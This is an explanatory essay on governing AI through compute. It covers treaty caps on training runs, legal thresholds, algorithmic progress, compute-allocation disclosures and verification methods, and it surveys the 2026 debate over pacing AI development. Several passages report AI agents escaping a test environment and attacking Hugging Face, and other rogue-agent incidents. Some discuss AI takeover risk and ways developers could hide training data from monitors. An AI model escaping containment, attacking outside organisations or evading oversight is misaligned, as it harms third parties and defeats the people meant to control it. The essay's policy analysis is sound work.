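If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, only existing chips could end up in hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect owners to declare most of these when an agreement begins, so inspectors would have to search for the remainder only once. They note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to an owner. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s gathered in one place could match the largest known training run in about 15 days.

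Optimists about detection can reply that old chips soon stop mattering. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, today's chips would make up 40 per cent of the world's stock in one year and 16 per cent in two. A developer with only old, hidden chips would fall further and further behind.

But this reasoning holds only if the frontier keeps moving. Anthropic is worried that whoever secretly continues during a pause could take the lead. Old chips would be good enough for that, because they perform as many operations as they did when new, and better algorithms get more out of each operation. If an agreement also stopped the production of new chips, as some of the proposals would, the old ones would keep their share of the world's stock.

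## Legal and treaty limits on the size of a training run

Chips, power connections and buildings physically limit the size of a training run. A law can instead set a threshold for the number of computing operations, which stays the same if a developer splits the run among several sites or rents chips abroad. European Union and California laws already include such thresholds. Neither forbids larger runs, but several groups have drafted international agreements that would.

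### The thresholds already in law

| Threshold | Where | What a developer above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | in force |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents | in force |
| 10^26 operations | California's SB 53 | publish safety information, report critical incidents | in force |
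| 10^26 operations | US executive order of 2023 | report safety tests to the government | revoked in January 2025 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the extra duties that follow. A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide which models count as general-purpose. According to *EU AI Act obligations on general purpose AI model providers*, a summary by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a model probably qualifies if its training exceeded that threshold and it can generate language, images or video. A model that only plays chess or transcribes speech does not qualify, even if its training took ten times as much compute.

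The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

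California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

President Biden's executive order used the same number. It required developers to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. It also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

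These thresholds work like the canal's inspections of very long ships, which may go through once officials have checked them.

### Who counts the operations

The EU Act counts all computation that improves a model before its release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating artificial training data. SB 53 also counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A company can't stay below either threshold by dividing one model's training into stages.

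But officials rely on the company's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that no government has set up an independent technical way to check them, or to find runs that a developer failed to disclose. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a model used. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not rule out another 22. It rated only nine of the 33 estimates as precise. Where a developer had published too little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from the model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

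Only two of the 33 models had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI called its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, so the figures for 2026 are projections. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 24 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a likely range of 12 to 38, and its growth rates imply about 77 above 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and between 10 and 80 if investment turned out much lower or higher than expected. The 10^26 threshold therefore probably covers a few dozen models now, up from one or two when California passed its law.

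### A proposed ban above 10^24 operations

The most detailed proposal for a true cap is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. They believe that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction, and they want to postpone such AI, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Existing models could stay in use. The draft has four main limits.

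| Limit | Rule | The authors' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | no training run may be larger | below the level they expect to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms, with some margin for better ones |
| 10^23 FLOP | no further training of an older model may be larger | many older models are public, so governments can't stop people using them but can stop large changes |
| 10^22 FLOP | larger runs need approval and monitoring | hobbyists would not reach it by accident, and models of this size have so far seemed harmless |
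| 16 H100-equivalents | owners must register larger clusters and keep them in monitored sites | a cluster this small is too slow for a banned run, and few individuals own one |

The first limit is strict. The paper describes it as slightly below the compute of models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times the limit. But the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 500 times the limit. By the paper's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it.

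The draft counts operations in either a 16-bit format or the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer can't halve the count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

The cluster limit follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s work in an 8-bit format at half their peak speed:

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s

At that speed, an unregistered group of chips needs 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A developer could finish sooner by combining several unregistered groups, so the draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 Gbit/s connect them, or if they work together on one task. A cluster also needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A trillion-parameter model takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so no unregistered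 group could hold a whole copy.

The memory rule is probably the more useful of these safeguards. Google's training experiment across four American regions used links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, far below the draft's figure. Chips connected that way would still break the rule if they were used for the same model, but an inspector would have to discover this.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, register them and move them into declared sites. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the new international authority could halt it later if the model showed worrying abilities. The authority could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

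The United States and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and either could veto a change to the limits. The veto would make the cap much harder to loosen than the canal's limits, which a single owner could relax whenever it was safe and profitable. The authority's director could change the cap's limits immediately in an emergency, but only for up to 30 days.

A treaty limit on training runs would still last only as long as both countries wanted it. One precedent the paper cites is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships. The treaty expired at the end of 1936 after Japan gave notice that it would leave, and Japan then built battleships of more than 60,000 tons.

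### Other proposed caps, and the politics

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a number for the cap in only four. The bans start at 10^24, 10^25 and, in two cases, 10^27 FLOP. No known run has reached 10^27, so the last two would still allow larger runs than any known so far. One of these two, by Miotti and colleagues, also forbids clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, and in practice that limit would bind long before the cap on total operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the largest cluster it allows could do about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in one year and would need almost eight years to complete 10^27.

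The proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand, which shows how little anyone knows about what size of training run is dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty and argue that it calls for a low limit, because setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. This argument will persuade only readers who already take the risk of extinction seriously. Others will notice that a cap at 10^24 gives up most of the benefits of better general-purpose models to guard against a danger that may begin only at a much higher level.

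The authors accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence between governments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* reported in October 2026 that the EU had backed a plan, led by Finland and Norway, for an international body to monitor AI safety (Uuk, 2026). Such a body would be far weaker than a ban. The draft agreement can't work without American support, but the United States opposes international regulation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax".

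### How quickly a fixed number ages

A fixed cap becomes looser every year, because better algorithms and training data reduce the operations needed for a given capability. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely.

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance in pretraining falls by a factor of about three a year. It comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models by Ho and colleagues. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the study as finding that this compute halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

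More recent estimates are higher, partly because they include training done after pretraining. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50 times. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because developers publish little about their compute and capability tests keep changing.

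Scher gave a higher estimate still in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. He measured how quickly the smallest training run that reached each of several capability levels had shrunk since 2023. The median was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. One critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, had produced the result. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still distrusted the method because its results for single capability levels ran from twofold to 30,000-fold, and noted that developers increasingly tune their models to do well on capability tests. But the critic predicted a roughly thirteenfold fall over the following year, not far from the twentyfold Scher expected. Threefold now looks too low as an estimate of how fast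 others can catch up with an existing model.

If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, then after t years

equivalent run with today's methods = cap × g^t

The table applies this to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows how far a government would have to lower the cap to keep the permitted capability at its starting level.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after three years | Time until it matches the largest known run | Cap needed after three years |
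|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10^24 | 9.0 years | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 5.7 years | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| 10-fold | 10^27 | 2.7 years | 10^21 |
| 50-fold | 1.3 × 10^29 | 1.6 years | 8 × 10^18 |

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer who obeyed the cap could, after three years, train a model that would take twice the compute of the largest known run to train with today's methods. Lowering the cap to 10^21 FLOP would prevent this in theory, but 16 unregistered H100s could complete a run of that size in 18 hours, so the cluster limit would have to fall too. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) writes that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

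A dollar spent on AI chips also buys 49 per cent more performance every year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). After three years it buys 3.3 times as much, so even at the threefold rate the cost of reaching a given capability would fall about 90-fold over that period.

### Whether a cap would slow the progress that wears it down

The table assumes that progress continues at its old speed under a cap, which may not be true. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured progress came from using more compute. It compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Because the advantage kept growing with the size of the run, developers gained efficiency each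 year partly by training larger models with the same invention, and a fixed cap would end those gains.

The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds at larger sizes. Ho also notes that models improved over the year before his article even though training compute grew little, and he attributes the improvement mainly to better data. A cap would probably slow efficiency gains but is unlikely to stop them.

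Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too. Their draft would ban or control work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. They worry about steady progress, but also that another invention like the Transformer could arrive without warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A completely different approach to AI might need very little compute.

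To enforce these restrictions, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier work. They cite as one precedent the American law of 1946 that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Few people had such knowledge when the law passed, whereas by the authors' own estimate millions now have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

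They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, and given their assumptions, they are right. A cap without research limits would probably delay a given capability by a few years. Someone who wants only that delay could accept the cap without restricting research.

The plan also leaves people free to use existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research substantially. This exemption has since become a greater weakness. In July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributions to the code of OpenAI's Codex showed signs of a boost from AI. Interviews with human researchers would reveal little about research that AI models do.

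### The fixed volume of a ship

Shipbuilders also learned to carry more within fixed dimensions, but they faced a limit that AI developers do not. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside. Even a bulk carrier shaped like a perfect box and built to the original locks' limits on length, beam and draft could displace only

289.56 × 32.31 × 12.04 ≈ 112,600 cubic metres

of fresh water, which weighs about 112,600 tonnes. A typical Panamax bulk carrier took about 52,500 tonnes of cargo through the canal. A box-shaped hull that weighed nothing would therefore have carried little more than twice as much, and no shipbuilder could come close to that.

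Three years of better algorithms could multiply the value of a fixed number of operations by 27, or by 1,000. These gains must have a limit, because learning anything requires some computation, but nobody knows where it is. Scher and colleagues point out that current models need far more data than a human does to learn, which suggests that algorithms can still improve a lot.

### Capability that the size of one run does not show

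Two models trained with the same compute in the same year can differ greatly in ability. Reinforcement learning is one reason. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI got better results from GPT-5 than from the larger GPT-4.5 run by giving a smaller model more training after pretraining. On some tests, models that reason at length before answering brought as large an improvement as the Transformer did.

The laws in Europe and California count reinforcement learning, so it is not a loophole. But it makes total compute less informative, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more capability than one spent on pretraining. This matters most for the draft agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models. Ho says developers have published too little about reinforcement learning for anyone to work out a trend, which makes that limit the hardest of the four to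 justify with evidence.

A developer can also use more compute when a model answers, by having it write out a longer chain of reasoning or make many attempts and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing compute thresholds and finds that none places any duty on this use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that a developer can cut the compute for each answer tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. If the exchange also works in reverse, a model trained at the cap could match one trained with 10 to 100 times as much compute by using ten times as much for each answer.

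That extra compute gives governments some control. Barnett notes that if dangerous results require a great deal of compute for each answer, only large clusters may be able to produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those clusters under the draft agreement.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a developer reuse the results of a large run in a small one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. At that ratio, a company could distil a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP into one that took 9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. DistilBERT was a small model with narrow abilities, so the saving may be smaller for a frontier model.

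Distillation weakens a reporting threshold more than it weakens a worldwide ban, because somebody has to train the stronger model first and a ban would forbid that. One reader of Scher's estimate argued that the rapid fall in compute would be less alarming for governance if distillation explained most of it. But a ban adopted now would come after the largest runs so far, and developers could use the resulting models as teachers for years. The draft agreement could address this by leaving distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that would work only above 10^22 FLOP, because smaller runs need no approval.

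### Whether training compute measures risk

Almost everyone who defends compute thresholds agrees that they measure risk badly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts who advised the state, calls thresholds of any kind imperfect, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold splits developers into two groups. It recommends that lawmakers compromise between what they would like to know about a model and what they can measure.

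The arguments for basing training limits on compute are practical. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute thresholds because they are objective and let officials act early, and it recommends that regulators be able to revise them quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such thresholds spare most of the industry, since only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so only once or twice a year. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

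*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) sorts experts into three groups by their views on compute thresholds. Some, including Heim and Koessler, support thresholds if governments design them well. Hooker rejects them as poor proxies for risk. Bommasani and others would accept them alongside measures closer to the actual harm. Critics point out that the superhuman protein model AlphaFold 2 took less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to train, while a mediocre chatbot can exceed that threshold if trained inefficiently.

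Much of the disagreement comes from using one compute threshold for two purposes. A government that wants to monitor only the few most advanced developers has to raise the threshold over time, because more and more ordinary models cross any fixed line, while one that wants to prevent a particular dangerous capability has to lower it, because that capability needs less compute every year. The EU has so far left its threshold unchanged.

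For the first job, a threshold set relative to the largest training run would need less revision. Epoch AI projects 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only about 11 that year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. But a developer might not know where the threshold stood if rivals kept the size of their runs secret.

Other proposals use criteria besides the size of a single training run. Governments could regulate companies by size, as SB 53 partly does with its revenue test, or limit the compute a company uses for research. They could also combine compute with the results of safety tests. The EU's researchers have studied test scores and the number of people a model reaches as possible criteria, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). These would probably identify risky models or developers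 better than compute alone. Under a law that only requires reports and safety measures, a crude compute threshold does little harm as long as officials can add models it missed, as the EU Act allows.

A ban has less room for error because test scores and user numbers are available only once a model exists, and by then the developer may have copied it. Barnett argues that governments could hardly prove to one another that they had deleted every copy. A cap therefore has to take effect before training starts, when officials can check the planned number of operations.

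## Checking how AI companies use their compute

A cap on single training runs does not restrict how a company uses the rest of its chips. The company can still run thousands of smaller experiments, or have copies of its existing models write code for the next one. In 2026 some researchers therefore proposed limiting the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. To enforce such a limit, officials would need to know how the company was using its chips.

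Lock staff at the Panama Canal can enforce the size limits by checking the hull, because a ship 106 feet wide fits whether it is carrying grain or cars. Measuring a data centre's buildings and power lines, however, doesn't reveal how much of the work inside is research.

### Why limit research as well as training

Building a model takes many experiments as well as the final training run, and AI models do a growing part of this research themselves. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, cites estimates by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could do all of this research by 2028. A cap on the largest training run would barely affect this work, because a typical experiment uses far less compute than a frontier training run.

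Research that continues during a pause in training also makes the pause less useful. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls the result a "software overhang". Suppose a government holds back a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a year, and in that year researchers cut the compute needed for a given level of performance tenfold. When the run goes ahead, it produces a model that would have taken 5 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. The developer then makes up much of the lost year in one sudden jump. Rivals could also steal the new methods before anyone has used them.

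The argument is weaker if researchers can only perfect new methods in large runs, as some of the evidence on algorithmic progress suggests, because delaying the runs would then slow the research too. But experiments need chips, so a limit on research compute should slow the research in either case.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. He gives a cap of 10 per cent on research compute as an example of a rule that would apply whatever happens. IFP prefers a conditional rule, under which companies would move chips and staff out of the riskiest research only after AI passed a danger threshold. That would be less of a burden if the danger never came, but governments would have to agree on the threshold in advance.

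AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a third approach, which would limit each company according to how risky its work is. Companies would then have a reason to choose safer methods even if these were ten times less efficient. The group thinks this would be ideal if a government ran it well, but prefers a less subjective basis for the limits because an incompetent or malicious government could get risk assessments wrong or abuse them.

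### From a log of every job to a published figure

Lifland proposed on 10 November 2026 that companies regularly report how they use their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. He calls these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could produce one.

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log also identifies the code, the data and any AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, it gives the model, the amount of text, and whether the company will train on the result. The company keeps the text itself unless it has promised the customer not to.

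2. It converts the hours to one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. A day's work by 10,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips, each worth about 2.3 H100s, comes to 552,000 of these.

3. AI systems and human staff sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not. The first group covers experiments on algorithms and data, the preparation of training data, training itself, and any use of AI agents for these purposes. Research that improves both safety and capabilities also belongs there.

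4. The company estimates how much of its compute was idle because chips were spare, broken or not yet in service.

5. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects from the group that does not improve capabilities.

6. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

The random sample gives outsiders specific projects to question, and projects that use more compute are more likely to appear in it. If a tenth of the compute in this group really went to capabilities research, 30 random picks would include at least one such project 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^30). Someone would still have to recognise from the company's description that the project was capabilities research.

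Dean and Larsen also want companies to face consequences for reporting false figures. They would start by including the disclosures in the safety plans that California's SB 53 makes large developers publish, and later require them in financial reports or under a dedicated law with real penalties. They expect chief executives would then check their own staff more carefully, for fear of signing something untrue.

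Their example shows the same company before and after it moves compute out of capabilities research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

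The first two rows add up to the company's capabilities compute, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. All the chips stay in the building, and the company has well over twice as much capacity to sell. A limit on the building's size or power supply could not produce this change, because it would restrict both customers and researchers.

In the version on the group's blog, Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the time to set up a more lasting measure, such as the treaty cap that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted.

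A company's research compute can still grow under a cap on the share of compute it uses for research. Cutting that share from 66 to 15 per cent would reduce its research compute by a factor of 4.4. If its total compute then grew 2.5-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips grew in 2026, its research compute would return to the old level after 19 months. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total as well.

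### How much an auditor could miss

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under a cap. This assumes that companies accept the measures. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any single detail, so the figure is better read as a target than as a finding.

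If the 6 per cent refers to a company's total compute, it is a large margin of error. A company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities research could be using 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. For a company with 3 million H100-equivalents, 6 per cent is 180,000, more than the 146,000 that could complete the largest known training run in 100 days. An audit this accurate could confirm that a company had moved most of its compute out of research, but the totals alone could not rule out one very large secret run.

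Lifland divides the auditor's job into checking that known chips are doing what the company claims and checking that there are no others. The second check depends on registers and on finding hidden data centres. Even at a known site, some jobs might be missing from the log. The company might also do some of its research on another firm's chips.

A company might also label capabilities research as something else. If it is under pressure to report little capabilities research, its researchers may come to describe borderline projects in whichever way helps, even without meaning to deceive. A canal official can settle an argument about a ship's beam by measuring it, but two honest auditors could disagree about how to classify a project that makes a model both easier to control and more useful. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities research, but they think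 the exact line matters little as long as no permitted research can improve capabilities very much.

Auditors also have to be independent of the companies they check. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated. OpenAI paid for the $400,000 worth of access to AI models that METR used in its inquiry, according to Stan (2026) in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The payment doesn't mean that METR went easy on OpenAI, but a permanent system could hardly depend on the goodwill of the company under investigation. A California bill, SB 813, would have the state certify independent verifiers by 2028. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than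 the methods for evaluating them.

### Checks for governments that do not trust each other

An auditor of an American company can rely to some extent on American courts and whistleblowers. The Chinese government could not rely on either to check American companies, and the American government would have the same problem in China. Researchers have therefore proposed checks that depend less on a company's own records.

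| Check | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | They examine the largest jobs and ask what these are for | Possible now, if governments let them in |
| Network monitoring | Devices on the cables observe the data that passes between chips or leaves the site | About a year |
| Recomputation | Inspectors repeat some of the declared work on machines they trust and compare the results | About a year |
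| On-chip records | Security features in the chip keep a record of its work that the owner cannot alter | About two years |

The one- and two-year figures are guesses from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which treats on-chip security as the most robust of these tools.

Recomputation deals with a problem that network monitoring cannot solve alone. Data centres send out large amounts of text both when they serve customers and when they generate attempts for reinforcement learning, so a developer might hide training material inside what look like ordinary answers. If inspectors can repeat a request and know almost exactly what the answer should be, the developer can hide very little in it. The proposal's target is to keep hidden data below 0.01 per cent of the output. Forty gigabytes of checked answers is enough for a million attempts of 10,000 tokens, but at that limit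 a developer could hide at most 4 megabytes, or about a hundred attempts.

Its author thinks developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that worked despite such checks, unless AI greatly sped up the research. That exception matters, because fear of AI-driven research is the main reason for wanting the checks.

Opinions differ on whether governments could start checking today. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors audit the jobs that use the most compute to see whether they are capabilities research. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training now would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to confirm that they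 stayed off. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

The two views are compatible if inspectors get full access. But a government that let foreign inspectors read every large job would expose its companies' secrets, and perhaps military secrets too. The technical checks are most valuable where governments refuse that access, and they are also the least developed. IFP wants an American government agency and the industry to build shared facilities for testing these checks, followed by one data centre where outsiders can verify everything.

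### The calls for pacing, July to November 2026

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter on the speed of AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the American government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. They argued that competition made it too hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

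OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In early September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

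On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

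His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same ongoing access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

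OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, supported the call. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

President Trump rejected the idea the next day, 13 September, while visiting Ireland. He accepted that guardrails were possible but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Vice President JD Vance was less dismissive, saying the same day that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it smartly, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls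 for AI pacing* (2026).

Trump's government had already shown that it could act quickly. In June it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law, since no law dealt specifically with AI safety.

Amodei had also asked for an antitrust waiver. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. Altman replied late on 13 September that the companies could start work without waiting for an exemption or new laws. Three days later, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy for Trump, told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and to slow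 down by themselves if their models frightened them.

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use

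2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work

3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too

4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the four layers limits the speed of research or requires a company to disclose how it uses its compute.

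On 7 October, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Companies could probably disclose their compute use without one, because each can publish its own figures without any agreement with rivals. An agreement among rivals to cap research at 15 per cent would be much more likely to need legal protection.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) asked for legislation that would include risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei still opposes a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

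### The case against slowing down

Many people who oppose a slowdown doubt that the danger is as great as Amodei thinks. Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls the risks overblown, though his company would lose sales if AI developers needed fewer chips. IFP takes the risks seriously but finds them hard to evaluate with existing evidence. It also points out that delay could hold back economic growth and cures for diseases. Amodei himself expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own estimate even a short delay could lead to many deaths.

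Critics also question the companies' motives. Sacks suspects "regulatory capture", in which established firms obtain rules that newer rivals cannot afford to follow. He adds that developers already have a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a cyberattack. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, that competition makes the risks worse, but notes that the company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Karpf concludes that the industry should not regulate itself.

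But in a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of Americans thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, as OpenAI and Anthropic had just done. But both pauses lasted only weeks, and a company that slowed for a year while its rivals carried on might lose its customers. Verified disclosures would help because each company could see whether the others were slowing too.

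Trump's main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said on 13 September, and if that is true, a one-sided slowdown could harm the United States more than any accident. The United States has received about seven times as much new AI computing power as China since 2022. If both countries spent 66 per cent of it on capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and only the United States then cut its share to 15 per cent, it would still have about 1.6 times as much research compute as China. This comparison is crude, because AI developers don't control every chip and Chinese companies also rent American chips abroad, but it suggests that a one-sided cap would remove most of the American advantage in research compute.

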